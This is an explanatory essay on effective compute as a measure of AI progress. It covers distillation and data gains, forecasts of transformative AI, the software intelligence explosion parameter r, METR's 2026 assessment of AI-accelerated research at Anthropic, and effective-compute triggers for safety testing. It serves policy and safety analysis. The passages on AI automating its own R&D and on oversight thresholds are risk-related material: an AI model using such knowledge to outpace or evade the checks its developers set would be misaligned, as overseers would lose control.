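Gains from targeted data are a poor substitute for compute because they apply only to particular tasks, while more compute lowers error across almost everything in the training text. Synthetic exam questions can make a model much better at exams but no better, or even worse, at recalling obscure web pages. The compute multiplier then holds only for the test used to measure it. If one dataset gives a tenfold gain in mathematics and another a tenfold gain in coding, they can't be multiplied to give a hundredfold gain in either.

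### Cheaper copies and larger runs

With ten times more compute, a developer can train a model that is better than any before it, but a tenfold efficiency gain may only reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, as distillation mostly does. Suppose the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A smaller "student" distilled from this "teacher" can come close to its performance with much less compute. But according to Epoch AI's newsletter, using another 10²⁵ FLOP for distillation would not produce a correspondingly more capable model.

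*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the limits of distillation using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute only up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger student models, and only if the teacher model already existed or had other uses. Given enough data or compute, distillation could not reach a lower error than ordinary training. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student. Some students outperformed their teachers, but these results do not support treating distillation as extra compute at the frontier.

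Most efficiency estimates count only the compute used to train the student model. Including the teacher's training would raise DistilBERT's total from 3% to 103% of the original model's compute.

Other innovations save few FLOP but make larger runs possible. Normalisation keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, and newer forms of it make training more reliable. Techniques for dividing a model among many chips do not reduce the arithmetic, but frontier training would be impractical without them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds memory-saving forms of attention to this group, which let models work with long documents. Such changes can have a multiplier close to one in small experiments, yet extra compute could not replace them if the old method fails in a large run. Much of their benefit appears as growth in training compute, so an analyst who attributes that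 growth to spending alone overlooks their contribution.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning also needs a capable model to start from. The method rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that this training would have been wasted on GPT-2. Forethought thinks the benefit of the training probably grows strongly with scale, but nobody has measured how its efficiency multiplier changes with compute.

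### A single multiplier over short periods

Over a year or two, a constant multiplier can be a reasonable approximation if the reference method is recent and the basic design, the kind of data and the test stay much the same. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.089 to a transformer with older components and 0.093 to a modern one. With compute growing 5× a year, that difference would change the multiplier by about 8% in one year and by a third in four. If the reference method were an LSTM, the change over four years would be roughly tenfold. An 8% error is trivial compared with the range of estimates for yearly efficiency growth, from 2× to 50×. The approximation is least reliable when a new design arrives, because small experiments may not show how much better it will be at frontier scale.

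## How forecasts of AI progress use effective compute

To forecast when a new kind of AI will arrive, a forecaster must estimate how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it the new system would take to train. The second estimate is harder because nobody has trained such a system. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra based her estimates of the compute required on comparisons with the human brain and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, this date may be more than ten years too late because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms and data would improve.

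### A training requirement in 2020 FLOP

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed Cotra's approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The report estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's model expresses the training requirement for each system as the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. His best guess for the 100% system is 10³⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient after 2020, a developer would need only 10³³ actual operations. In the model, the 20% system needs 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap.

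If effective compute grew at a steady 1.2 OOMs a year, crossing the gap would take a little over three years. In Davidson's model, growth speeds up because AI takes over a growing share of tasks in the wider economy, chip research and software research as effective compute rises. Investors then spend more on training, and chips and algorithms improve faster. All three changes raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Two things slow the loop: each further improvement takes more research than the last, and the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. Davidson gave even odds that the crossing would take less than three years, and a 25% chance of less than one.

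Today's models are hard to place on this scale. If efficiency grew 3× a year in the five years after 2020, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 1/800 of what the 20% system needs. If efficiency grew 10× a year, the run was equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, half of what that system needs. Both rates are within the range of published estimates.

### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

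Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted the OOMs of effective compute gained between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and asked whether the next four years would bring as many. Training compute had grown by 3.5 to 4 OOMs and algorithmic efficiency by one to two, for a total of 4.5 to 6. From 2023 to the end of 2027, he expected two to three more OOMs from compute and one to three from efficiency, with a best guess of about five in total. The earlier jump had taken models from roughly a preschooler's level to that of a bright high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size could plausibly produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

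The third ingredient is "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and training from human feedback. Aschenbrenner adds unhobbling on top of the five OOMs but doesn't give it a fixed number. For example, on agent tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, GPT-4 solved 5% as a raw model, 20% as first released, and nearly 40% with later post-training and tools.

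Growth in compute has been close to this path. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used 1.4 OOMs more 28 months later. That is 0.6 OOMs a year, compared with the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. Efficiency has probably grown faster than the 0.5 OOMs a year he assumed, since Anson Ho's best guess is a full OOM a year. But Ho's figure includes post-training, much of which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling. Updating the forecast with Ho's figure for efficiency and then adding unhobbling would count those gains twice.

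The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's forecast is converting OOMs of effective compute into abilities. Effective compute could grow by five more OOMs on schedule without producing an automated researcher, because we can't calculate what such a system requires from a comparison with schoolchildren. By October 2026, METR had found that AI systems were not yet carrying out major model-training work on their own. Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, and some forecasters now expect an automated researcher in 2027.

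### A multiplier for half of progress

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The scenario divides AI progress into growing compute and improving algorithms, and attributes about half of current progress to each. It applies an "AI R&D progress multiplier" only to algorithms, because AI researchers can find better methods sooner but cannot build data centres. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

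The multiplier on algorithmic progress is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027, when OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any human. By September 2027 it is about 50. If hardware growth and algorithmic progress contribute equally, a multiplier of M makes overall progress (1 + M)/2 times as fast, so making algorithmic progress three times as fast only doubles the overall speed. In the scenario, OpenBrain also builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Grok 4 used.

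Some of the same authors now maintain the AI Futures Model, which uses effective compute to represent AI capability. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute such a system takes. The first version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with about a 50% success rate. But it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or how fast time horizons grow with effective compute.

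Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates company revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2× uplift now and 20× for an Automated Coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The full model uses such estimates to calculate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, then simulates how soon companies will reach it.

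The August version also simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm improves a model only after someone trains a model with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland cautions that the forecasting model assumes data improves in step with algorithms, and that forecast timelines would probably be longer if it didn't.

The model's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that effective compute needs a capability measure anyway, to define when two models are "equally capable", and that a single number for training compute describes modern training less and less well. The model converts linearly between the two scales, using the current index score of 161 and the current growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, each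 order of magnitude corresponds to about 13 points; if it grows by 1.7, each corresponds to about 9. Both growth rates fit the same index scores, so the scores can't determine which rate is right.

The same update compared *AI 2027* with events and found that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### Whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades

Once AI can do all the research itself, progress might keep accelerating even with no new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the argument. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Against this, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The balance depends on a parameter called r, the returns to software research:

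r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose hardware is fixed and a doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, but with twice as many researchers it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress accelerates if r is 2, because each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and slows if r is 0.5, because each takes twice as long. The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. The number of researchers the company can run depends on how efficiently models run, while most estimates of r draw on how efficiently they are trained, so the calculation assumes that the two improve together.

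Eth and Davidson measured research input by the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho points out that many rely on efficiency growth of about 3× a year, which may be too low. Because r is a ratio of exponential rates, raising that figure to 10× a year multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

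But Ho also argues that the usual calculation exaggerates r. The formula attributes all measured efficiency growth to research, even though some of it comes from larger training runs, which increase the gains from scale-dependent improvements. Training compute would barely grow during a software intelligence explosion, so that part of the growth would disappear. Ho knows of no model of the explosion that accounts for this. Better data might avoid the problem, for example if AI could build better training environments without larger runs. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, though still possible, and estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

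Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. Its size depends on how companies measure efficiency. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records an efficiency gain of 3.3×. To measure the gain from research alone, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

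The bias is modest in this example because the reference is only a year old. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure every few months, which would reduce the bias further. His reply doesn't apply to estimates of r that rely on efficiency measured against much older methods, such as the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues.

When r is near the threshold, even a modest correction can move it to the other side. Replacing 3.3× with 2.5× lowers the exponential growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Davidson asks companies to publish both measurements, which would largely settle the size of the correction.

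### Anthropic's acceleration

In all these forecasts, AI speeds up its own development at some point. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether this had begun at Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR measured how fast capability was growing on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of estimating an efficiency multiplier.

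Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

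Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) lists data on algorithmic improvements and detailed estimates of AI's contribution among the missing material. The public can therefore see that capability grew faster, but cannot see the efficiency multipliers that would show why.

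Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result to what it implies for researchers. If only the efficiency multiplier is growing faster, its growth has to speed up by more than that of effective compute as a whole. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times. As a rough check, in the earlier example compute grew 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grew 15× a year. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 15², or 225×, a year. With compute still growing 5×, efficiency would have to grow 45×. That is near the top of Ho's range, so either efficiency is growing extraordinarily fast or index points do not follow the logarithm of effective compute as closely as this calculation assumes.

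Efficiency gains in turn need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up these gains by some factor requires raising labour by the square of that factor. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff gave figures as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave those little weight because the staff had answered quickly.

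Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this leaves out a likely change in research compute, the chips used to run experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Using a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. For example, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect in logarithmic terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

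Tadepalli infers the extra chips mainly from the company's incentives. If Anthropic bought chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI still caused the acceleration indirectly. The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters more for policy than for attribution, because if the acceleration depends on extra chips, a limit on research compute would slow progress even if AI researchers kept improving.

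Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that this acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025. Both changes may reflect the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made at different times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a result from one of METR's own checks that fits this view. When models from other companies are included, the acceleration falls to 1.4×. But accepting this explanation means setting aside the evidence that METR saw and could not publish.

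Forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take 80% of METR's estimate and get a speed-up of about 1.7× due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The new evidence is a measured pace of capability growth, but the forecast still depends on how effective compute responds to more research.

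Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a weaker conclusion about the feedback loop. Progress roughly doubled while training compute kept growing at its usual rate, which counts against the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing by itself. But the result does not show what would happen if training compute stopped growing, which is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

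### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Anthropic has also used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and another every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version kept the factor of four but applied it to performance in risk-relevant areas. Effective compute quadruples in about six months if it grows 15× a year, and in a little over four months if it grows 50× a year. Tests triggered this way automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up, but only if the company can measure its own efficiency gains.

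The version in force since July 2026 bases its threshold for automated AI research on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause plausibly be AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra reads METR's findings as evidence that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Tadepalli's objection matters in practice because the threshold depends on what causes the acceleration. If extra research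 chips count as a separate input, AI may be responsible for too little of the acceleration to meet the threshold.
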